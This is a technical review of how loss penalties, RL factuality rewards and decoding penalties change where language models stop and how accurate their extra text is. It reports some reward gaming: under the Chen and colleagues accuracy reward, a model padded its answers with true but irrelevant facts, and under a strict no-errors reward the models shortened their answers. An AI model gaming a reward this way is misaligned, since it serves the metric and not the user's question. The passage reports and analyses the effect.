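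The marked words in GPT-4o's worked examples all fall mid-sentence, where EOS has almost no probability. According to the softmax calculation, penalising them would have almost no direct effect on stopping. Some marked spans in the real data probably start a sentence, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model, which had more than 40% of its tokens marked in unfaithful dialogue summaries. EOS is a plausible alternative at those positions and could gain probability from the penalty.

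Task-vector negation probably affects EOS directly. If the second copy learned from whole unfaithful summaries, it also learned where to end them, and the subtraction removes some of that learning. If both copies learned exactly the same thing about stopping, then with ε = 0.3 the final model would keep 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of it.

Huang and colleagues give no average lengths, but they print the summaries that the baseline and the three methods produced for one dialogue, in which Pam asks Robert to collect balloons for a birthday. The baseline summary has 45 words and includes the false claim that Robert provides the shop's address. The gradient-ascent summary has 30 words, the unlikelihood summary 37 and the task-vector summary 39. All four have two sentences, the number specified in the prompt used to collect the dialogue summaries, so the example provides little evidence about stopping.

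Huang and colleagues also report BARTScore, which uses a separate model to estimate how probable the source is given the summary, so a summary that covers more of the source should usually score higher. BARTScore rose above the baseline in nine of twelve comparisons under unlikelihood training and fell below it in nearly all of them under task-vector negation. Huang and colleagues consider the measure unreliable here and draw no conclusions from it. At most, the scores suggest that unlikelihood training did not improve faithfulness simply by making summaries cover less of the source.

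Developers can also leave unsupported words out of the training loss instead of penalising them. Goyal and Durrett (2021) did this with the summaries they used for training. The loss at those positions then neither raises nor lowers the probability of the unsupported word or the end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

### When one error costs the whole reward

Reinforcement learning usually scores the whole answer, so a penalty for a false statement also applies to the EOS token. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to answer questions with or without a supporting document. In the strictest version of the reward, an answer scored 1 if a judge model found no unsupported or contradictory sentence in it, and 0 otherwise.

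This reward strongly favours short answers. If each factual sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five of them earns the reward 77% of the time and one with twenty only 36% of the time. An answer with no factual sentences always earns it. Under the optimal-stopping rule, the best policy is to make no factual claims, because true sentences earn nothing and false ones are penalised.

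In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. This is consistent with the finding that a negative advantage on EOS discourages stopping, because the advantage depends on how an answer compares with others to the same question, and answers that stop early can have a positive one. Suppose 100 answers reach the end of the same sentence, and 20 stop there while 80 continue. If 60% of those that stop and 30% of those that continue are free of errors, the average reward is 0.36. Stopping then has an average advantage of +0.24 and continuing has an average advantage of −0.06 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation), and both make stopping more likely.

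Wang and colleagues responded with a fixed penalty for answers that were too short to judge. They also tried adding other terms to the reward. One term rewarded the number of supported sentences, another rewarded answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, and a third rewarded covering a checklist of points written for each question. The table gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence and the average number of factual sentences, over four sets of test questions.

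| Reward | Qwen3-4B: error-free answers | Qwen3-4B: factual sentences | DeepSeek 8B: error-free answers | DeepSeek 8B: factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 16.0 | 21% | 19.4 |
| No errors | 41% | 11.7 | 51% | 8.6 |
| No errors, supported sentences, preference | 31% | 19.9 | 50% | 8.9 |
| No errors, checklist, preference | 27% | 24.9 | 38% | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 36.0 | 15% | 34.5 |

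Much of the apparent gain from the strict reward could come from the models writing less. If errors were independent and each sentence stayed as reliable as before, cutting the DeepSeek model's answers from an average of 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6 would raise the share of error-free answers from 21% to about 50%. The measured share was 51%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, compared with a measured 41%. These estimates are rough because errors cluster and the averages combine very different questions.

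In the last row, where the checklist was the only reward, Qwen wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, and the share of error-free answers fell from 21% to 10%. By the same calculation, it would have fallen to about 3% if each sentence had stayed as reliable as before. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the share of error-free answers. The longer answers therefore contained more errors in total, but their sentences were not clearly less reliable.

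Rewarding supported sentences did not reliably prevent short answers. The reward term was 0.1 × log(1 + F), where F is the number of supported sentences, so going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.065. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, going from 10 to 20 sentences lowers the chance of an error-free answer by 0.24, from 0.60 to 0.36. This fits the DeepSeek model, which stayed at about nine factual sentences, but Qwen wrote more than it had before training. The preference term may have contributed to Qwen's longer answers, since judges often prefer fuller ones, though the experiment did not test it separately.

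Shortening biographies achieves little when a model doesn't know the facts. When the DeepSeek model wrote without a source document, the strict reward cut its biographies from 13 or 14 factual sentences to about five, but the share with no errors rose only from zero to 4% or 9%, depending on the judge.

### Safe facts that miss the question

A reward for the share of true claims is less harsh, because one error no longer costs everything. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on the web. If an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, its reward is

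F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. Answers in the wrong format earn −1.

The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also changes the best length. In the earlier example, sentence k is false with probability 0.05k. If each sentence makes one claim, the best answer under plain precision, F/T, is a single sentence, with an expected score of 0.95. With the added 1, a single sentence has an expected score of only 0.475. The adjusted score still favours stopping early, but the best answer now has five sentences and an expected score of 0.708.

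Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of fact-seeking questions. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons in which a judge chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | All claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
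| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 45.7% |

The accuracy reward alone cut unsupported claims by more than half and raised the number of supported ones. But judges preferred the original model's answers, and adding the detail term strengthened that preference. The model had learned to fill its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In theory, this padding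 is expected when training rewards safe sentences. Adding the relevance term brought the trained model's preference rate back above 50%, and Chen and colleagues chose accuracy plus relevance as their main version. That version made 23% more supported claims than the original model, and its share of unsupported claims was 23.1 percentage points lower.

These runs also show that longer answers are not necessarily less accurate. In the two versions with all three terms, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 15.6 claims per answer. Of these added claims, 4.2 (27%) were unsupported, almost the same share as in the shorter answers (28%). The longest answers had a third more claims than the original model's, but fewer unsupported ones. However, the extra facts were often less relevant. Each setting also had only one training run, so the results can't establish a general rule.

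Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question. This stage alone reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. It contained no penalty, but accurate answers tend to be short, so the examples probably taught the model to stop sooner. Reinforcement learning then quickly made answers longer before their length levelled off. The main version still made fewer claims in total than the original Llama, probably because of the earlier fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning used Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by answer length, so that division can't explain the growth.

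The same link between accuracy and brevity affects direct preference optimization. When Chen and colleagues paired a more accurate answer with a less accurate one, the more accurate answer tended to be shorter, and they found that training on such pairs could make the model's answers much shorter. They therefore kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. With this restriction, the trained model made 25.7 supported claims per answer and 67.8% of its claims were supported, but judges preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

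### Paying for coverage makes answers longer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get a model to state more of the facts it could already produce. They sampled eight answers to each question from the model before this training, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the most important correct ones as a checklist of about eleven facts. A second model, trained on checked claims, estimated how likely each claim in a new answer was to be true. The reward combined coverage of the checklist, accuracy on its facts, and the average of the second model's estimates for all claims in the answer.

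They also added a length penalty, which is zero up to 850 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens. With the weights that worked best, covering one more of eleven checklist facts adds about 0.023 to the reward, as much as the penalty subtracts for 27 tokens beyond 850. Beyond 850 tokens, a longer answer therefore raises the reward only if it states new checklist facts briefly.

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B in this way, its responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then levelled off. They attribute the growth to the coverage reward and say the length penalty limited it. But the average response stayed below the length at which the penalty begins, and the penalty was close to zero throughout. Growth may have stopped because the model had already covered most of the checklist. Li and colleagues did not report a run without the length penalty. Their version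 of GRPO divides by answer length, which could also have lengthened some answers.

The longer answers were no less accurate. On the LongFact question set, the share of supported claims was 0.704 for the trained model and 0.685 for the original model with ten examples in its prompt. A measure that counts up to 64 supported facts rose from 0.614 to 0.776, equivalent to a rise from about 39 facts to 50.

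Removing the coverage terms left the average truth score as the only factual reward. On Wikipedia-based questions, the share of supported claims then rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but the score for the number of supported facts, this time counted up to 32, fell from 0.661 to 0.369, or from about 21 facts to 12. On LongFact, that score rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633, so rewarding truth alone did not make the model say less on every kind of question.

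Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, report a clearer case of longer answers with more false content. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents and rewarded it for the share of requirements it met, from a list of at least seven. The median answer grew from 1,492 tokens to 2,569, and the median reasoning before it from 7,626 to 10,481. The share of tasks on which the model met every requirement rose from 22.8% to 24.6%, but it more often failed requirements that told it to avoid hallucination. The paper describes that increase only as "about 2%".

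This kind of reward can favour adding doubtful material. If one of ten requirements forbids unsupported claims, an extra paragraph that breaks it but satisfies two others raises the score by 0.1. The training algorithm may also have contributed, because Wu and colleagues used GSPO, which has a larger bias towards long answers at low accuracy than GRPO does.

They then repeated the training with a penalty on reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens. The median length fell to 4,012 tokens for reasoning and 1,754 for answers, but the share of fully successful tasks fell to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning. They do not report whether hallucination failures also fell. The penalty mainly limited the reasoning, so this drop doesn't show that shorter final answers are worse.

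### Correcting a false statement instead of avoiding it

A model that has just written a false date could correct it, rather than leave such dates out or stop early. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to do this using probes, small networks that read another network's internal activations.

One probe finds factual claims as the model writes, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the estimate is high enough, the system opens a separate context and asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and their scores form part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. During training, the reward probes read the activations of an unchanged copy of Gemma, which makes it harder for the model to learn activations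 that fool the probes.

The full system reduced false claims by 58% when it chose the best of 32 possible interventions. The paper attributes 10 percentage points of this to the trained model's own answers before any intervention, 13 to resolving false claims, and 35 to inserting the interventions into the answer as the model writes it, which made later claims more accurate. With the same probes and inserted interventions, the original model reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

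The probes detected only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the detected claims, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%.

Even so, the trained model did not become more accurate by saying less. Without interventions, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With interventions, the average fell to 59.1, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the model being more cautious after seeing its own errors corrected. The interventions also add text, so answers with fewer claims do not necessarily have fewer tokens.

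The reward applies to the short retraction or correction, not to the long answer that contains the error, so it does not directly reward or penalise the long answer's EOS token. The number of claims stayed nearly constant, so any indirect effect on stopping through shared weights was probably small in this experiment. In rare cases, however, repeated or severe interventions made the rest of an answer degenerate.

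### Penalty scope and answer length

The table compares these experiments by what training penalised in an answer. None of the six papers includes a stopping probability in its main results, so the entries on EOS are inferred from how each method assigns its loss or reward.

| Experiment | What counted against the model | EOS inside the penalty? | Reported change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, gradient ascent and unlikelihood | Marked false words | No; faithful summaries taught EOS | None reported |
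| Huang and colleagues, task-vector negation | Weight changes learned from unfaithful summaries | Probably | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, no-errors reward | Any unsupported sentence | Yes | Sharp early drop in DeepSeek; factual sentences 16.0 → 11.7 (Qwen), 19.4 → 8.6 (DeepSeek) |
| Wang and colleagues, checklist only | Missing points | Yes | Factual sentences 16.0 → 36.0 (Qwen), 19.4 → 34.5 (DeepSeek) |
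| Chen and colleagues, preference pairs | The less accurate answer | Yes | Supported claims 23.5 → 25.7, with pairs matched for length |
| Chen and colleagues, accuracy and relevance | Unsupported claims and less helpful answers | Yes | Longer during training; all claims 45.6 → 39.8 compared with the original model |
| Li and colleagues | Missing facts, false claims and excess length | Yes | About 100 → 700 tokens |
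| Wu and colleagues | Unmet requirements | Yes | Median answer 1,492 → 2,569 tokens |
| Prasad and colleagues | Poor retractions and corrections | Not the EOS of the long answer | Claims per answer 63.6 → 63.4 |

These experiments do not show that penalising false spans makes models keep writing and add errors. That would require evidence that the penalty lowers the probability of stopping, that answers then get longer, and that the added text is less reliable. The only experiments that penalised false words alone measured none of these three effects.

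The experiments on whole answers can't show how token-level penalties affect stopping, because their rewards changed the value of stopping directly. The no-errors reward made short answers safer, and the coverage rewards made long ones more valuable. Wu and colleagues found longer answers with more hallucination, but they rewarded the model for meeting more requirements, which is a simpler explanation than a side effect of penalising false words. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that answers could become fuller without a larger share of their claims being false.

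Huang and colleagues already have two models that nearly suit the comparison of EOS probabilities suggested earlier. The baseline and the unlikelihood-trained model learned from the same faithful summaries and differ mainly in the penalty.

Summarisation is an easy test, though, because the source supplies the facts and the prompt can set the number of sentences. Writing a biography without a source would be a more informative test, because the model can run out of facts it has learned while it still has room to write.

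## Penalties applied to particular words during generation

Developers can also discourage a word without training the model. If a token has probability p and the decoding software lowers its logit by α, the probability of every other token grows by the same factor:

1 / (1 − p(1 − e^(−α)))

This factor is always above 1, so EOS gains probability at that position unless the penalty also covers it. The squeezing effect, in which EOS loses probability to a more likely token, comes from training and can't happen here. A decoding penalty can therefore make answers longer only by lowering the EOS logit or by leading the model to write different text.

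### Repetition, frequency and presence penalties

Three common settings discourage tokens that have already appeared. Let c be the number of times a token has appeared so far. A frequency penalty f and a presence penalty r change its logit z to

z − f × c − r × (1 if c > 0, otherwise 0)

The frequency part grows in proportion to the count, as Modular explains in the documentation for its inference software. The presence part stays the same after the first use. A repetition penalty θ rescales the logit instead:

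z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if z is negative

The rule needs two cases because dividing a negative logit by θ would raise it, according to a comment in the code of MindNLP, a language-processing library. With θ = 1.2, division lowers a logit of 2.0 to 1.67, and multiplication lowers a logit of −2.0 to −2.4.

In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the frequency and presence penalties count only the text generated so far, while the repetition penalty also counts the prompt. An unfinished answer doesn't contain its own EOS token, so the first two penalties lower the logits of tokens already used but not the EOS logit. Suppose that at the end of a sentence EOS has a probability of 0.20, words already used together have 0.60, and new words together have 0.20. A presence penalty of 1.0 would raise the probability of stopping to 0.32. If this happened at the end of every sentence,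 the average answer would shrink from 5 sentences to 3.1.

The repetition penalty can lower the EOS logit directly in a conversation, because the prompt includes the earlier turns and the chat template usually ends each of them with the same end-of-turn token. A penalty of 1.2 lowers an EOS logit of 2.0 to 1.67. If no other logit changes, a stopping probability of 0.20 falls to 0.15, and the average answer grows from 5 sentences to 6.6. If the EOS logit were 20, it would fall to 16.7, the same stopping probability would drop to 0.009, and the average answer would grow to 113 sentences. The penalty can therefore affect two models with identical probabilities very differently, because it depends on the size of the logits, while the softmax depends only on the differences between them.

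In practice, the penalty also lowers the logits of many words that could open the next sentence, which partly offsets the effect. If every plausible token has already appeared and has a positive logit, dividing those logits by 1.2 only makes the choice more random.

A library could avoid the problem by exempting stop tokens, but vLLM defines the repetition penalty by whether a token has appeared, with no stated exception for them. MindNLP's code for a related penalty changes the logit of every token in the prompt, without checking for EOS. Some software counts only recent text. For example, one configuration posted in the forum thread *Gemma4*, about a Google model that loops during reasoning, applies a repetition penalty of 1.08 to the last 4,096 tokens, so a stop token from an earlier turn no longer counts once the reply is longer than that window.

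*Utilities for Generation*, in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation, describes an inverse penalty that makes tokens from the prompt more likely. If a developer set both this penalty and the standard repetition penalty to 1.2, an EOS logit of 2.0 would rise to 2.4 and then return to 2.0.

The inverse penalty is meant to reduce hallucination in tasks such as summarisation by encouraging the model to use words from the source. In the documentation's example, a small model without the penalty continues the text "Alice and Bob. The third member's name was" with "not mentioned" and stops. With the penalty at 1.2, it writes that the name was Bob, then repeats the sentence. The penalty made this output longer and introduced a false claim, though one example from a small model can't establish a pattern.

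Runaway output alone doesn't show that a penalty has lowered the EOS logit. *Endless repetition in output*, a GitHub issue by andypotato, describes a speech-transcription model running in vLLM that repeated "I think" about 2,000 times before continuing the transcript. The issue doesn't link the loop to a penalty on EOS. Raschka says the wrong end-of-turn token can also cause endless output, with a chat model writing both sides of a conversation.

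### Removing "Wait" from a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" just after they reach a result, when they could instead stop thinking. If "Wait" and similar words have a combined probability of 0.60 at that point and the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 0.10, banning the words raises the token's probability to 0.25.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested such a ban, which they call NoWait. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and listed frequent words that seemed to signal reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "maybe" and "check". The software gave a large negative logit to every token containing one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". The table shows accuracy and average length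 in tokens, without and with the ban.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 7,542 → 5,267; 91.3% → 95.5% | 14,142 → 11,907; 73.3% → 71.3% | 15,240 → 10,548; 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 6,366 → 4,524; 90.0% → 96.0% | 15,161 → 11,185; 70.0% → 69.3% | 16,257 → 12,490; 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,424 → 5,560; 97.5% → 96.7% | 12,720 → 10,732; 81.3% → 83.3% | 14,987 → 12,930; 66.7% → 64.4% |

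Answers got shorter in all nine comparisons, while accuracy rose in five and fell in four. If the model was still thinking when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, its answer counted as wrong and as that many tokens long. Some of the improvement in both measures could therefore come from fewer truncated answers, but the paper gives no truncation rates. It also gives no probabilities for the end-of-thinking token, so the effect on stopping can only be inferred from answer length.

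The ban did more harm on some other tasks. On one benchmark, answers from Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, shrank from 5,734 tokens to 2,269, and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation, lost more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on the reasoning format they learned to imitate. But these models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, which did not have the same losses, so either distillation or size could explain the difference.

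*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested an even smaller distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a logit penalty on eight similar words. The penalty shortened the model's answers by about 1,000 tokens at each of five difficulty levels, with little loss of accuracy, so distilled models don't always need these words. The experiment also suggests that removing a few words can save so much text because using one makes more of them likely. After the researchers inserted a single "wait", the probability of further "wait" tokens rose as much as 100-fold at nearby positions.

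### Penalising a change of approach

"Alternatively" usually has a different function from "Wait". It can appear in the middle of an unfinished attempt, where the end-of-thinking token is unlikely. Penalising it there mostly raises the probability of words that continue the same attempt.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found that wrong answers changed approach much more often than correct ones. According to two models used as judges, over 70% of the wrong answers abandoned at least one approach that could have led to the correct result. Their penalty lowers the logits of words that signal a switch by α during the first β tokens of each new attempt. With α = 3 and β = 600, the values they chose, a switching word with a probability of 0.60 drops to 0.07. After 600 tokens of an attempt, the model can switch without penalty.

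With the penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 answers to each of 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although the penalty cut its switching words from 13.8 per answer to 5.7 and increased the average distance between them from 580 tokens to 942. The paper doesn't report total answer lengths under the penalty. Multiplying the number of switches by the average distance between them suggests that the portion of R1's answers containing switches shrank from about 8,000 tokens to 5,400. This estimate excludes any text after the last switch, which could have grown.

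*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switches were more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. This link doesn't show that switching causes mistakes, because a difficult problem can cause both. The accuracy gains under the penalty are better evidence, though most were small.

### Blocking the end of thinking

Banning the end-of-thinking token directly lengthens a model's reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to make the reasoning model s1-32B. Whenever the model tried to stop thinking, the software could block the token and append "Wait". With repeated blocking, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7% (from 15 correct problems to 17), at an average of 7,320 thinking tokens.

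They also blocked the token twice and compared what happened when they appended different words.

| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked stopping, appended nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Blocked stopping, appended "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Blocked stopping, appended "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
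| Blocked stopping, appended "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without appending anything lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The opening formula suggests a possible reason. If the end-of-thinking token has a probability of 0.95, banning it makes every other token 20 times as likely, so the model has to continue with a token that was improbable before the ban. Appending "Wait" gives it a familiar way to start another check. However, the differences are small, and the AIME gain in the last row is a single problem.

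In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), researchers replaced "Wait" with a new token and trained its internal representation for this purpose. The new token raised accuracy more than "Wait" did on tasks where "Wait" helped, but had no significant benefit on other tasks. This fits the Countdown experiments, in which extra text helped mainly when the model could check its own work.

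Muennighoff and colleagues report in *s1* that the benefit of blocking the model's attempts to stop levelled off after six blocked attempts. They also report that blocking too many attempts can send the model into repetitive loops instead of further reasoning.

### Why loops rarely reach EOS

Reasoning models also get stuck in loops without a penalty that keeps them from finishing. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems and counted an answer as looping if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose answers it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

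Their explanation starts from steps the student can't learn. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't learn which of five possible steps is correct, it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has 30%, so it becomes the most likely choice, and the student may make it again at every similar point. By the same reasoning, a model that hasn't learned which name comes next could spread its probability over many names and leave a generic sentence, or EOS, as the most likely choice. Whether it then repeats itself or stops would depend on which of the two was more common in training.

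Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small Transformer that learned to find paths through a graph. The model reached the right destination 5.5% of the time when it always took the most likely step, compared with 20% for random guessing. Sampling more randomly broke most loops, but even in a version of the task where this greatly improved accuracy, paths averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

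A loop also strengthens itself. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero once a loop began. The model's attention was concentrated on the start of the text and the last 128 tokens. As repeats filled that recent text, they drew more attention and made another repeat more likely. They also found that many of these loops began when the model had failed to solve a problem but kept trying instead of ending its answer.

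This explains why EOS becomes so unlikely, although neither paper reports its probability. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.999 wherever the model could stop, EOS has a probability of at most 0.001, and the loop would run for at least about 1,000 repeats on average. If the software always picks the most likely token, the loop continues until the token limit.

A frequency penalty can break a repetition loop because it grows with each repeat. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.999 and the end-of-sequence (EOS) token has 0.001, their logits differ by about 6.9. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, EOS would become as likely as the repeated token after about 70 repeats, if the model's own logits stayed the same. Presence and repetition penalties don't grow with each repeat. But a frequency penalty also affects ordinary words. In an answer that uses "the" 200 times, the same setting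 would lower that word's logit by 20.

Loops are much more common on some tasks than others. Duan and colleagues wrote 700 test problems that require long calculations or careful tracking of many steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of these, compared with 7% of AIME 2025 problems, while Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on looped on 5%. A detector that used the models' hidden states caught 64% to 76% of loops made of repeated statements, on average more than 1,300 tokens before the text itself began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, so ending an answer at every alarm would cut off much useful reasoning.

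### Training against one token at one position

Banning a word everywhere also removes its good uses. A more selective method penalises the word only where it starts something unwanted. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Antislop* for phrases that language models overuse in fiction. For example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing.

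One decoding program waits until the model has written a complete unwanted phrase. It then returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This avoids banning every word that begins with the same token, but the repeated attempts made generation 69% to 96% slower in tests.

They therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases, using a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example contains the text up to an unwanted phrase, the token that began it (the rejected token) and several suitable alternatives (the chosen tokens). For each chosen token, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit. The main part of the loss is the weighted average of

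log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

over the chosen tokens. The weight of each term shrinks to zero as Δ reaches a margin m, so training stops pushing once a chosen token is far enough ahead. Two further terms hold logits near their original values, loosely for the chosen and rejected tokens and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

The probability of EOS can still change. In one run with the default settings, the chosen logits rose by 1.23 on average, the rejected ones fell by 3.93 and the others fell by 0.26. Suppose the rejected token starts with a probability of 0.60, the chosen tokens share 0.30, EOS has 0.05 and everything else has 0.05. If EOS is not one of the chosen tokens, these average changes lower its probability from 0.05 to 0.035, because the chosen tokens gain more probability than the rejected token loses. This is a calculated example for the trained position, and Paech and colleagues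 report neither EOS probabilities nor answer lengths.

FTPO's restraints helped preserve writing quality. With a list of 2,000 patterns, FTPO cut unwanted phrases by 92%, and the model's writing score rose from 67.8 to 68.9 out of 100. DPO on the same examples cut the phrases by 82% and lowered the score to 63.0. In a separate test, removing the margin from FTPO reduced the score to 19.6.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) applies FTPO to repetitive loops and calls the method Antidoom. Liquid AI is reporting on its own method, and the report's writer, Sam Paech, also led the work on *Antislop*. The system generates answers to hard mathematics and coding problems and looks for passages that repeat at least four times. It uses the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token and up to 20 other likely tokens as the chosen ones.

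After training, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. For Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% when the software always picked the most likely token. With fewer loops, more answers should reach the end-of-sequence (EOS) token before the length limit, but Liquid AI doesn't report stopping probabilities or truncation rates.

The tokens that started loops were mostly ordinary words. In the early LFM2.5 model, "the" started 11.4% of loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. If a few such words dominated the training examples, the model would learn to avoid them too strongly, which Liquid AI found harmed its reasoning. The company therefore limited these words' share of the examples.

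They also had to stop training early, usually when the chosen tokens were ahead of the rejected one in only 35% of examples, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even successful training could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, so they sometimes repeated the whole process.

Test scores rose for both models, and Liquid AI attributes its own model's gain entirely to the reduction in looping. This is plausible, because a model stuck in a loop may never reach an answer, and the training examples contained no new solutions. A stronger test would compare score gains on problems where the original model had looped with gains on problems where it had finished normally. If the explanation is right, nearly all the gain should come from the problems where it had looped.

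## Measurements of what the extra text contains

When a model becomes less likely to stop, the harm depends on whether the sentences it adds are true. Researchers have measured how accuracy changes over the course of long answers, but not in models penalized for false spans.

### How false sentences add up

Suppose again that sentence k is false with probability 0.05k, so that every sentence from the twentieth on is false. If the model stops with probability h at each sentence end, it reaches sentence k with probability (1 − h)^(k−1), so the expected number of false sentences is

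Σ_k min(0.05k, 1) × (1 − h)^(k−1) = (0.05/h²) × [1 − (1 − h)^20]

| Stopping probability | Average sentences | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 44% |

Halving the stopping probability doubles the length but multiplies the number of false sentences by about 3.6. Of the five added sentences, 3.2 are false on average. If every sentence had the same 25% chance of being false, the number of false sentences would only double, from 1.25 to 2.5. The rest of the increase comes from the assumption that each sentence is less reliable than the one before.

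### Drift in biographies

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) tested whether reliability declines in this way. They had Llama 2 70B write 500 short biographies, used a second model to split them into individual facts, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The average biography contained 44 facts, of which 45% were correct.

A biography's drift score measures how far its correct facts are separated from the incorrect facts that follow. To calculate it, the list of facts is cut in two at every possible point. Each cut gets the average of two numbers, the share of facts before it that are correct and the share of facts after it that are incorrect. The highest average is the drift score, and the cut that produces it is the drift point. If 88% of the facts before that cut are correct and 78% of those after it are incorrect, the score is 0.83. A score of 1 means that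 all the correct facts come before all the incorrect ones.

The average score was 0.78 for both Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. This average overstates the pattern, because the method picks the best cut for each biography. If the first fact is correct and 55% of the others are incorrect, cutting after the first fact gives (1 + 0.55)/2, or about 0.78, whatever order the others come in. Two checks by Spataru and colleagues are more convincing. When they required at least three facts on each side of the cut, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. When they shuffled the facts in high-scoring biographies, the shuffled order scored as high as the original less than 2% of the time on average.

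They then tried ending the biographies earlier. An oracle stopped each one at its drift point, but it relied on the fact-checking results and so could not work in practice. A simpler rule ended the text as soon as EOS was among the model's five or ten most likely tokens. Under a third rule, the model wrote several versions of each biography and stopped when the sentences became less consistent with the other versions. The numbers of true and false facts in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

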